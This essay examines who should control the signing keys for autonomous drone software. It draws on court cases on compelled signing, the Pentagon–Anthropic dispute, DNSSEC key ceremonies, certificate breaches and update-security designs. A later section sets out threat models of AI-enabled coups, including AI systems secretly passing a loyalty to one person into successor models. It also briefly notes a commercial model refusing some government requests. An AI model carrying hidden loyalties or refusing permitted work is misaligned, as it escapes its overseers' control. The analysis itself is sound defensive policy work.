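
In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes rules for when an autonomous weapon should lose and regain permission to attack. He is mainly concerned with enemy jamming, but one of his rules would also restrain people who sign updates.

Oktenli gives the example of a drone that loses satellite navigation while circling in search of a target. It correctly stops attacking, but the software restores its full permission to fire as soon as it receives a single good position reading. An enemy could therefore influence when the drone may fire by turning a jammer on and off. Oktenli thinks the drone should lose permission immediately but regain it slowly, after the readings have stayed good for a while, an independent source has confirmed them, or an operator has given fresh approval.

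He would also tie each restored permission to the conditions that justified it, including the version of the AI model. If the model changed before the drone fired, the permission would lapse. An update could then leave all 1,000 drones in the example able to fly and track targets but unable to attack. To restore permission after an update, the army should require fresh approval from its officers, because if good readings were enough, the new model might be evaluating the evidence for its own permission.

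One drawback of the rule is that the signing office could keep the force from attacking by sending one update after another. Oktenli discusses a similar problem, in which an enemy jams continuously, and proposes letting the drones keep lesser permissions, such as moving, relaying data and returning to a safe area. That would keep the force partly useful, but the office could still veto its use of weapons.

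An office that could change only the model would lose much of its power to direct the drones, because it would need the officers' approval before they could fire. It would keep that power if it could also rewrite the code that grants and withdraws permission, since it could then remove the approval requirement.

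## Can a government force a private company to sign?

The company that built a drone may also be the one that signs its software. If the company refuses to sign a change, a government could demand its signing key, order it to sign software the government has written, or order it to write and sign the new software itself.

Once a company hands over its key, the government can sign whatever it likes without asking again. If the company only has to sign, it keeps the key, and the government must come back for every new signature. If the company also has to write the software, its engineers will know what the software does, and some of them may object or tell others.

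When a government orders a company to sign an update, the government has made the decision, but the company still appears to be in charge because it has the key and the update carries its signature. A forced signature passes the drones' checks just as a willing one does. An officer who checked the signature might assume that the company had tested and approved the update as usual.

The best-known court cases about such demands come from criminal investigations, in which the government wanted to read somebody's data.

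### Lavabit hands over its key

Lavabit was an American email service with more than 400,000 users. In 2013 the government obtained court orders to monitor one suspect's email and demanded the company's private encryption key. According to the South Carolina Law Review's *In re: Under Seal*, anyone with that key might have been able to read every user's data.

Lavabit objected for that reason. The court fined it $5,000 a day until it gave in, and its founder, Ladar Levison, closed it soon afterwards. He believed it could no longer claim to be secure, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *In Re: Grand Jury Proceedings*. The ACLU had supported Lavabit in court.

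On appeal, the U.S. government (2013) argued that a search warrant could lawfully compel a company to produce its keys, and that producing them had not unreasonably burdened Lavabit. According to Homan and Kincaid (2013), in *United States v. Lavabit*, the appeals court upheld the penalty in April 2014 only because Lavabit had not properly raised its objection in the lower court. *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that the court did not decide whether the law requires companies to disclose their keys.

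Lavabit also used its key to prove to customers' computers that they had reached the real Lavabit, so anyone who had the key could in principle have impersonated the company. Levison could limit the damage by shutting the service down. A drone maker that closed in protest would achieve much less, because its drones would still accept software signed with the surrendered key.

### Apple and the special software

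In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone one of them had used, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to remove that feature and the limit on guesses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the order also indicated Apple could be asked to write custom software.

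Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" (quoted in the government's application, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*). This wording is too general to make clear whether a court can order a company to write software.

Kevin Bankston, a technology policy specialist, said the court was in effect telling Apple to build malware and "then cryptographically sign that software so the iPhone will trust it". In CIO Africa's *Apple ordered to assist in unlocking iPhone used by San Bernardino attacker*, he warned that a court with this power could probably also force other companies to secretly install malware through automatic updates. A drone force that installed updates automatically would be open to the same kind of order.

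Apple asked Pym to cancel the order. Prosecutors opposed this in *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2016). They wrote in a footnote that the FBI could change the software itself if it had Apple's source code and signing key. They said they had not demanded these because they expected Apple to like that even less, and they cited the Lavabit case. A government can therefore threaten to take a company's key to persuade the company to sign.

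Pym was due to hear the arguments on 22 March, but the hearing never took place. The FBI got into the phone with outside help, and the government dropped its request before she ruled on Apple's objections.

Prosecutors in New York had asked Apple to do something easier, which was to bypass the passcode on an older iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, a suspect in a drugs case. Apple said it could do this but would not without a court order, according to Midpage's *In re Apple, Inc*. Even so, the magistrate judge refused the request later that February. He had heard arguments from both sides, whereas Pym had issued her order on the day prosecutors asked for it. Neither decision binds other courts, so it remains uncertain what courts can make a company sign under the All Writs Act.

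### Secret notices in Britain and Australia

Britain has a more specific law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice. The notice requires a company to maintain the means to help with interception warrants and other authorized investigations. A judicial commissioner must approve it. Companies generally may not reveal that they have received a notice, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. The campaign group Liberty (2026) says notices compel companies to change their services. If a change required new software, the company would presumably sign and distribute it as its own.

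Apple received such a notice in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes its terms, citing a document from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The notice required Apple to "provide and maintain a capability to disclose" data from its cloud backups, and it applied to users worldwide. These were only "assumed facts" because the government would not confirm that the notice existed.

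In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional service that encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them. Without it, Apple keeps the keys to those backups and can answer lawful requests for the data.

Britain withdrew the first notice after American objections and issued another covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, and by August 2026 Apple had begun a second. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served Apple with a notice. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows", according to *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide* from Rebel News, a partisan outlet that took its quotations from another report. The government does not have to withdraw the notice, according to TechRadar's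 *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and a final hearing is expected in 2027.

The public learned of the first notice because somebody leaked it to the Washington Post and because Apple visibly withdrew a product. A drone maker with one military customer would have no such product to withdraw. The judicial commissioner who approved the notice would still know about it, but wouldn't necessarily see the software the company writes to comply with it.

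Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, officials can issue notices compelling a company to give help it can already provide or to build new capabilities. They may not require a "systemic weakness", roughly one that would affect a whole class of technology. It is unclear how that limit would apply to an update for a single army's drones. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

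Each country's parliament wrote these laws for police and intelligence work, so a government that wanted a drone maker's signature would more likely use its powers over defence suppliers.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The main American law of this kind, the Defense Production Act of 1950, clearly lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before its other orders. A drone maker that already sells software updates could therefore have to supply them to the armed forces first.

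The act does not plainly allow the president to dictate what those updates contain. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government could argue that signing updates is part of the service the company sells. That argument would be strong for a routine repair but weak for a file that changed who commanded the drones.

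### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department's terms of use for Claude had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. According to Lin's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department replied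 that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools could safely do.

Pete Hegseth, the department's head, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He told them that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

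Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation. But Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, which suggests the department could not replace Claude immediately.

Anthropic had less power over the department than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests. According to undisputed evidence in Lin's order, the company can't see what the department asks Claude, enforce its terms of use by technical means, or alter or shut down a model already in use. To change Claude, it has to train a new model, which the department and its contractors test before approving. A company whose updates went straight to a force of drones would have far more control.

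Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, claimed that Anthropic wanted a part in operational decisions. He said its leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. That arrangement would have given Anthropic a veto it couldn't enforce, much like an American promise to consult an ally, because the company had no way to stop a deployed model if the department didn't call.

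Anthropic also trains limits into Claude, so the model might refuse a task even if the contract allowed it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before making the designation. She also found that the law in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary and did not apply to a supplier that openly insisted on its terms.

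On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case but held that the law in this case did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

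Katsas's concern is reasonable, because testers can't be sure of finding everything that training has put into a model, but it applies to every AI supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden, so its argument there depended on whether it trusted the company.

For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s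 Case Next?*).

Neither ruling settles whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits, because Hegseth excluded the company instead of compelling it.

### Who should be able to refuse?

The best argument for compulsion is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces fight. If an army needs a company's consent to repair or update its drones, the company can weaken the army during a war by refusing, and voters can't remove the company's directors. The government could switch to another supplier, but probably not quickly enough.

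Forcing a company to sign is more dangerous when the government wants to change whom the weapons obey. A president who wanted a force of drones to obey him instead of its officers would need the maker's signature on a new list of commanders. If he could order the company to sign and forbid it to tell anyone, the officers might not find out until the drones rejected their orders. Congress and the courts might find out even later. A company that could refuse, or at least take the order to a judge, would give them time to act.

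But companies are not very dependable guardians. They need the government's business, and Anthropic feared that the full set of measures against it would reduce its revenue by billions of dollars in 2026 alone. A president who expected one company to refuse could also give the contract to another.

A law could deal with these dangers separately. It could require companies to keep supplying repairs and routine updates during a war, which would remove most of their veto. It could also forbid them to sign a new list of commanders until a judge or a committee of legislators had approved it. Changes to targets may often be too urgent for that procedure, but a change in who commands the force seldom is. The law would also have to stop the government from demanding the signing key, because a government that had the key could sign without the company.

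## How have civilian systems split signing authority, and where has it failed?

A law can forbid a company to sign certain changes, and engineers can divide the power to sign so that nobody can use it alone. The most elaborate public example of this division protects the internet's naming system. Web browsers relied on a worse system, in which for years any one of hundreds of organizations could vouch for any website. In 2011, a break-in at one of these organizations exposed people in Iran to spying.

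### Two safes and seven people

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists who runs each ending, such as .org or .uk. Anyone who could forge this list could send people to false addresses, so its operators sign it. Programs called resolvers look up names for users, and many check the signatures.

Two organizations share the job of signing the DNS root zone, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. Verisign, an American company, has a key that signs the entries in the zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organization, has the root key, which signs only other keys, including Verisign's. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the part of ICANN's organization that looks after the root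 zone, sets the rules for the root key in its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). Nobody who helps control one key may help control the other.

IANA keeps the root key in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site stores the key in a hardware security module, a protected device that signs data but releases the key only as an encrypted backup. Staff usually take a module out four times a year for a key ceremony, where they sign the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months.

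The module is in one safe, and a second safe contains seven deposit boxes. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), an older version of the current rules, different people know the two combinations. Each box contains a smartcard and needs two keys to open. The employee who runs the ceremony has one key, and an outside expert called a crypto officer has the other. The module will not sign anything until three of the seven officers insert their cards, and they must stay while it is active. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes, so the protection comes from the boxes.

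IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current officers, seven for each site, from 13 countries. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can rebuild that key. None of these people may be directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.

Staff write a script for each ceremony, and an internal witness confirms that everyone followed it. Outside witnesses can attend under escort. The people in the room need to know that the keys they are about to sign came from Verisign, so the signing computer can check that the keys follow from the previous set, or a Verisign representative can read out the keys' digest.

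The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* includes a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script, a copy of the script with notes made on the day, and the computer logs. It also includes the signing computer's operating system, so outsiders can examine the software the staff used.

### One in a million

Using the key takes at least seven people: the administrator, the internal witness, one person for each safe and three officers. IANA estimates that if 5% of the people it trusts were dishonest, the chance of finding enough people willing to collude would be less than one in a million.

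This figure is easy to check. Suppose a site has two people for each of the four staff positions. The chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75%, and the plotters need a dishonest person in every position. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying the probabilities for the four positions and the officers gives about one in three million.

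The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to cheat. But the administrator and the internal witness are both staff, so one manager could pressure both. If everyone except the officers colluded, the chance of success would rise to about one in 270.

### When the key holders could not travel

Each root key signature is valid for at most 21 days. Staff make a three-month supply at each ceremony, so if the ceremonies stopped, the supply would run out and resolvers would start rejecting the root zone's keys.

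In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a signing ceremony because a safe would not open. Then the pandemic stopped the outside key holders from travelling to the next one. Slides from ICANN (2020) list the options, including drilling into the key holders' deposit boxes, as staff had already done for two who had resigned. The slides also mention that the sites' design allows staff to use the signing key in a disaster without the minimum number of key holders, although nobody had properly defined when they could do so.

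The officers agreed to post their keys to California in tamper-proof bags, according to The Register (2020). Different ICANN employees each kept the keys sent to them. Only seven people were in the building for the April ceremony, and the officers took part online. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains that staff planned to make nine months of signatures instead of three so they would not need another ceremony that year.

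The module still required three cards, but ICANN's employees now had access to all of them. For one ceremony, the rule that outsiders must take part depended on ICANN's good behaviour. The officers had consented and anyone could watch, so this was a sensible response to the emergency. But it means the officers have a weaker veto than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. Staff may force open a box if its key is unavailable, and IANA's management may still approve departures from the normal procedures in a disaster.

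The officers are better at preventing secret use of the key. If ICANN drilled open their boxes without a good reason, they would find out and could tell everyone. An army that copied the ceremony would find it harder to get this protection, because it would write exceptions for disasters such as war and would want to keep its reasons for using them secret.

### Replacing the root key

IANA replaced the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. It had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Many resolvers automatically trust a new key after it has appeared for 30 days in data signed with the old one. Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had accepted the new key.

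The old key no longer signs anything, but resolvers still trust it. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules its revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the root zone for 22 March. IANA can return to the old key until it is revoked. Logs from the August and November ceremonies show that staff prepared signatures both for continuing the change and for reversing it.

The long overlap protects resolvers that are slow to update, but a stolen key can't be replaced as gradually. IANA can publish an emergency replacement within 48 hours, and operators would then have to install it in their resolvers. An army would have this problem with drones in storage. A drone that missed the whole changeover would trust only the old key, so it would reject genuine updates and might accept false ones from anyone who had stolen that key.

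### DigiNotar

Web browsers rely on certificates, in which an organization called a certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browser makers choose which authorities to trust, and in 2011 a browser would normally accept a certificate for any website from any trusted authority.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Intruders broke into its network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates on 10 July. The security company Fox-IT investigated for the government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), identified at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had checked with DigiNotar whether that certificate was still valid. This suggests somebody was using it to intercept Iranians' connections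 to Google, probably including their email.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for Google and did not warn the public. The Google certificate had existed for seven weeks when, in late August, a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome did so because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of authorities that could vouch for Google.

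Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, so it could not have protected its users by choosing a more careful authority. The system was in effect a 1-of-n quorum, in which any one authority could sign for any site, so every authority that the browser makers added gave attackers another one to compromise.

DigiNotar's records were too unreliable to show whether the intruders had issued other certificates. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting the company altogether, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

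### Entrust loses its place

Browser makers will also remove an authority for poor compliance, even if nobody has broken into it. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Earlier that year Entrust had found errors in about 26,000 certificates and had been slow to revoke them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, soon followed Google.

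Chrome kept accepting certificates that Entrust had issued before a cut-off date in November, so websites had time to find another supplier. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor the next year. The threat of removal gives certificate authorities a strong reason to be careful, but it works because websites can easily switch suppliers. An army that relies on one drone maker could not remove that maker's key without giving up repairs and updates.

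Browser makers also have a great deal of power, much like that of a root key holder, because they decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust.

### A valid signature on bad software

In 2020 SolarWinds, an American company, signed and distributed updates to its network management software that contained a hidden way in for hackers. The intruders had tampered with the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the signatures were genuine and customers who checked them had no reason to reject the updates.

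About 18,000 customers received the corrupted software. US officials, who blamed Russian intelligence, later said the hackers had used it to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The first bad updates came out in March, and the security company FireEye exposed them in December while investigating a hack of its own systems. A quorum of honest signers would not have helped if they had only confirmed that the package came from SolarWinds' own engineers.

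### One old key at Microsoft

In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge sign-in tokens, which prove to a service that a user has already logged in. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

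Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked on government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the email service accept it. Microsoft should also have retired the key by then, but it had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021. Using separate keys for separate jobs gave no protection because the program that checked the signatures did not enforce the separation.

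The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department paid for detailed activity logs that many other customers did not have, and its staff had set up an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained the key.

### Public logs

After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google proposed making every certificate public, using a method set out in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). An authority sends each certificate to public logs, which return a signed promise to include it. Chrome now rejects new certificates that lack these promises. Google, or any other website owner, can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

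The design makes it hard for whoever runs a log to change old entries. The log calculates a digest of each entry, then of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest covers everything. Changing an old entry would change that final digest. Anyone can confirm that a certificate is in a log of a million entries by checking about 20 digests.

A log reveals misuse but doesn't prevent it. A browser might accept a false certificate hours or days before the website's owner finds it. With weapons, the harm could already be done by the time anyone discovers the misuse.

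An army could put the digest of secret software in a public log while keeping the software itself secret. It could add random data to each package before calculating the digest, so that outsiders could not test guesses about the contents. Inspectors with security clearances could later demand the package behind every digest. The army's drones would have to reject any package whose digest was not in the log, or a dishonest signer could send them software without logging it. An enemy could still count the updates and might notice a burst of them before an offensive. A closed log would prevent this, but then only the few people with access could notice a suspicious entry.

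### Witnesses who must sign

The operator of a log could show a device one version and the inspectors another. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Ford and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to prevent this: a device accepts an authority's statement only if enough independent witnesses have also signed it. The witnesses' signatures combine into one short signature, which the device can check without an internet connection. In a test, more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds.

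A witness might confirm only that it has seen and recorded the statement. Someone who stole the authority's key could then still get bad software approved, but not in secret. If the witnesses also tested the software and refused to sign anything suspicious, they could prevent some misuse as well as reveal it.

Witness signatures could suit secret software better than a public log, because the witnesses could be a few dozen cleared people in different organizations. A drone whose communications are jammed could still check the signatures. As with any quorum, though, the witnesses would need to be independent of one another, and enough of them could block an urgent repair by refusing to sign.

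### A key that never exists in one place

ICANN's three officers switch on a module that contains the whole root key. With threshold signatures, the whole key never has to exist in one place where it could be stolen, even when it is created. *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) describes a scheme in which each holder contributes a random part when the group creates the key, so the scheme needs no dealer who knows the whole key.

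Holders can sign a message without revealing their parts of the key. In a simplified example, the key is 7, one holder has 3 and the other has 4, and neither knows the total. Signing a certain message means multiplying the key by 5. The first holder calculates 15 and the second 20, which add up to 35, the same as 7 times 5. A real scheme adds random numbers so that nobody can work out the 3 from the 15.

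Threshold signatures prevent misuse by anyone who controls too few key-share holders, but they don't reveal or reverse misuse that does occur. The finished signature looks like an ordinary one and does not show who took part in signing.

The mathematics works equally well for secret software. But the American military lacks general NSA approval to use it, and the agency's preferred method for signing firmware is harder to split because it relies on digests instead of the kind of multiplication in the example.

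### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework is a set of rules for distributing software safely even after someone has stolen a key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) introduced the ideas behind it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. It has four main roles:

- The root role lists the keys for every role and how many signatures each role needs.
- The targets role approves the software packages.
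- The snapshot role records which versions belong together.
- The timestamp role confirms, often daily, which snapshot is the latest.

The timestamp key has to be on a networked computer because it signs so often. A thief who took only that key could keep devices from learning about new updates for a while but could not make them install false ones. The root keys can stay in a safe. If someone steals a key for another role, the holders of the root keys sign a new list without it. To change the root keys, they need enough signatures from both the old set and the new one.

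The framework therefore prevents some misuse and can reverse misuse that does occur, at least on devices that are in contact. It doesn't require anything to be published, so a military could use it for secret software.

The rule for changing root keys could also protect a drone's list of commanders, as long as ordinary updates can't replace the program that checks the rule.

| Remedy | Does it prevent misuse? | Does it reveal misuse? | Does it reverse misuse? | Could it work for secret military software? |
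|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public logs | No | Yes, if someone reads them | No | Only with digests or a closed log |
| Witness cosigning | Partly, if the witnesses test the software | Yes | No | Yes, with cleared and independent witnesses |
| Threshold signatures | Yes, unless enough holders collude | No | No | Yes, but the NSA has not generally approved them |
| The Update Framework | Partly, if a thief has too few keys | No | Yes, for devices in contact | Yes, if ordinary updates cannot change its rules |

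None of the four would reliably have stopped the SolarWinds updates, because the company itself approved them. Independent builds would have had a better chance. Two teams turn the same source code into a finished package on separate computers, and the signers compare the results. If intruders have tampered with only one computer, the packages will differ. This method also works for secret software, but the second team needs the source code, which a drone maker may not want to hand over. It can't catch a harmful change in the source code, because both teams would build the same altered code.

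## Where should custody of codes for autonomous forces sit?

ICANN could give the cards for its root key to internet experts who had little to gain from misusing the key. A government choosing custodians for an armed force's codes has a harder job, because most of the qualified people work for the government, sell to it or hope to lead it.

### A force that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the most detailed account of what could happen if custody of the codes sits in the wrong place. Even dictators need soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Forethought argues that autonomous weapons could remove this check. A plotter might not need to control the whole force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

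A head of state might openly have the weapons built to obey him, arguing that he is already the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the developers might train the weapons to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. A company's chief executive might instead make the weapons secretly loyal to himself. If AI systems did most of the company's programming, he could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation of AI systems, and each generation could pass it on until it reached the military. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might also break into many weapons at once, which would be easier if the weapons shared the same software.

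Custody of the signing key would help most against the head of state, because he would need someone to sign any change to the software. Software with a hidden loyalty would look normal, so an honest custodian might sign it. A hacker who found a way around the signature check would not need the custodian.

Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Each officer could command a small group of them, so that a general who wanted a thousand drones would have to persuade the officers below him. Alternatively, a large group could act together, but only on orders approved by several senior officials. Bigger changes of aim would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought also recommends that governments buy from several independent suppliers that use AI from different developers, since otherwise one developer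 could corrupt all the weapons. It also suggests an off-switch that does not depend on the AI model and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens.

These are sensible proposals, but requiring several officials to approve an order achieves little if the head of state can dismiss all of them, or if one office can sign software that removes the requirement. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It argues that other powerful people would resist, and that some leaders would try to seize power only if it happened to be easy. This is persuasive about opportunists, but a leader who had planned a coup for years would probably start by removing the safeguards.

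### What has changed since the report

Forethought was writing about AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Hacking therefore looks like a nearer danger than it did when Forethought wrote. Anthropic gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first, which meant that a private company was choosing who could defend themselves.

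The Pentagon has moved closer to the kind of force that worries Forethought. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and it warns that fast wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

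In June, a few months after the dispute with Anthropic, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. This should make it harder for a company to slip a hidden loyalty into an update, but it also works against Forethought's proposal that contracts let companies veto especially dangerous uses. The memorandum does not specify which official gives the government's approval. If one person in the president's office can give it, the rule offers no protection against abuse by the president.

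### Six possible custodians

The ratings in the table are rough judgements. "Capture" means that somebody gains control of the custodian without taking its keys by force.

| Custodian | Independence from the commander | Speed | Competence | Secrecy | Who might capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military command | None | Very fast | High on operations | Good | Its own commander |
| Signals agency | Low, if it belongs to the defence ministry | Fast | High on cryptography | Very good | The defence minister, or a few insiders |
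| Separate civilian agency | Moderate, if its heads are hard to dismiss | Moderate | Low at first | Good | Whoever appoints and funds it |
| Bodies named by legislators or judges | High, unless one party controls everything | Slow | Low without technical staff | Fair | The ruling party |
| Supplier | Moderate, since it needs the government's business | Fast | Very high on its own software | Good | Its executives, or the government |
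| Ally or international body | Very high | Very slow | Varies | Poor | Foreign governments |

Giving custody to the military command is the easiest choice but the worst one for preventing a coup, because the command already gives the orders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a single four-star headquarters for its scattered drone programmes to begin work by 1 October 2027. If that headquarters also held the signing key, its commander could change both the drones' orders and whose orders they accept.

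The NSA, the American signals agency, knows more about protecting keys than any other candidate. Trump's memorandum already gives its director a part in writing standard methods for testing military AI. However, the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, and since 2010 its director has usually also led US Cyber Command, which fights in computer networks. The NSA would be well suited to keeping the signing equipment, but another body should make the final decision.

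Legislators and judges are harder for a president to control, though the president's party may hold a majority in the legislature. Few could judge a software update, so they would depend on technical advisers, who could mislead them. Legislators and judges would be most useful on simple questions, such as whether a new list of commanders is lawful.

A supplier understands its code and could refuse an improper request. But it wrote the code, so its signature doesn't protect against its own engineers.

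An ally would be the most independent custodian, so few governments would accept one. In a dispute, the ally could disarm the force by withholding repairs, as the United States could do to most foreign owners of the F-35. An international body looks even less likely. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that a human check targets chosen by AI during talks on rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026. Governments that reject a shared rule about targets are unlikely to give an international body their keys.

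### The Atomic Energy Commission's bombs

The United States has tried civilian custody once, with the atomic bombs themselves. In July 1945 the military controlled the bombs and the orders for using them. According to Knight-Boyle, General Leslie Groves drafted the directive for the attack on Japan, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. It ordered the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August, and more "as soon as made ready". President Truman took no part in drafting it. Knight-Boyle thinks this exclusion was probably a major reason Truman took control of further use of the bombs that August.

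In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian agency that took over the bombs at the start of 1947. Soldiers still guarded the storage sites. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the bombs to the armed forces. The military argued that its crews needed to know the weapons they would use, and that handing them over after a surprise attack would waste time. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, argued that its scientists had to keep inspecting and improving the bombs, and that such a destructive weapon should stay in civilian hands. Truman sided with Lilienthal. Later that year, the National Security Council adopted a paper that left any decision to use the bombs to the president.

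The commission's custody let it stop a general from using nuclear weapons without the president's approval, because crews normally stored a bomb without its nuclear core and could not use it until somebody inserted one. But the law let the president order the commission to hand over weapons whenever he thought it necessary, so the commission could not stop a president who wanted to act alone.

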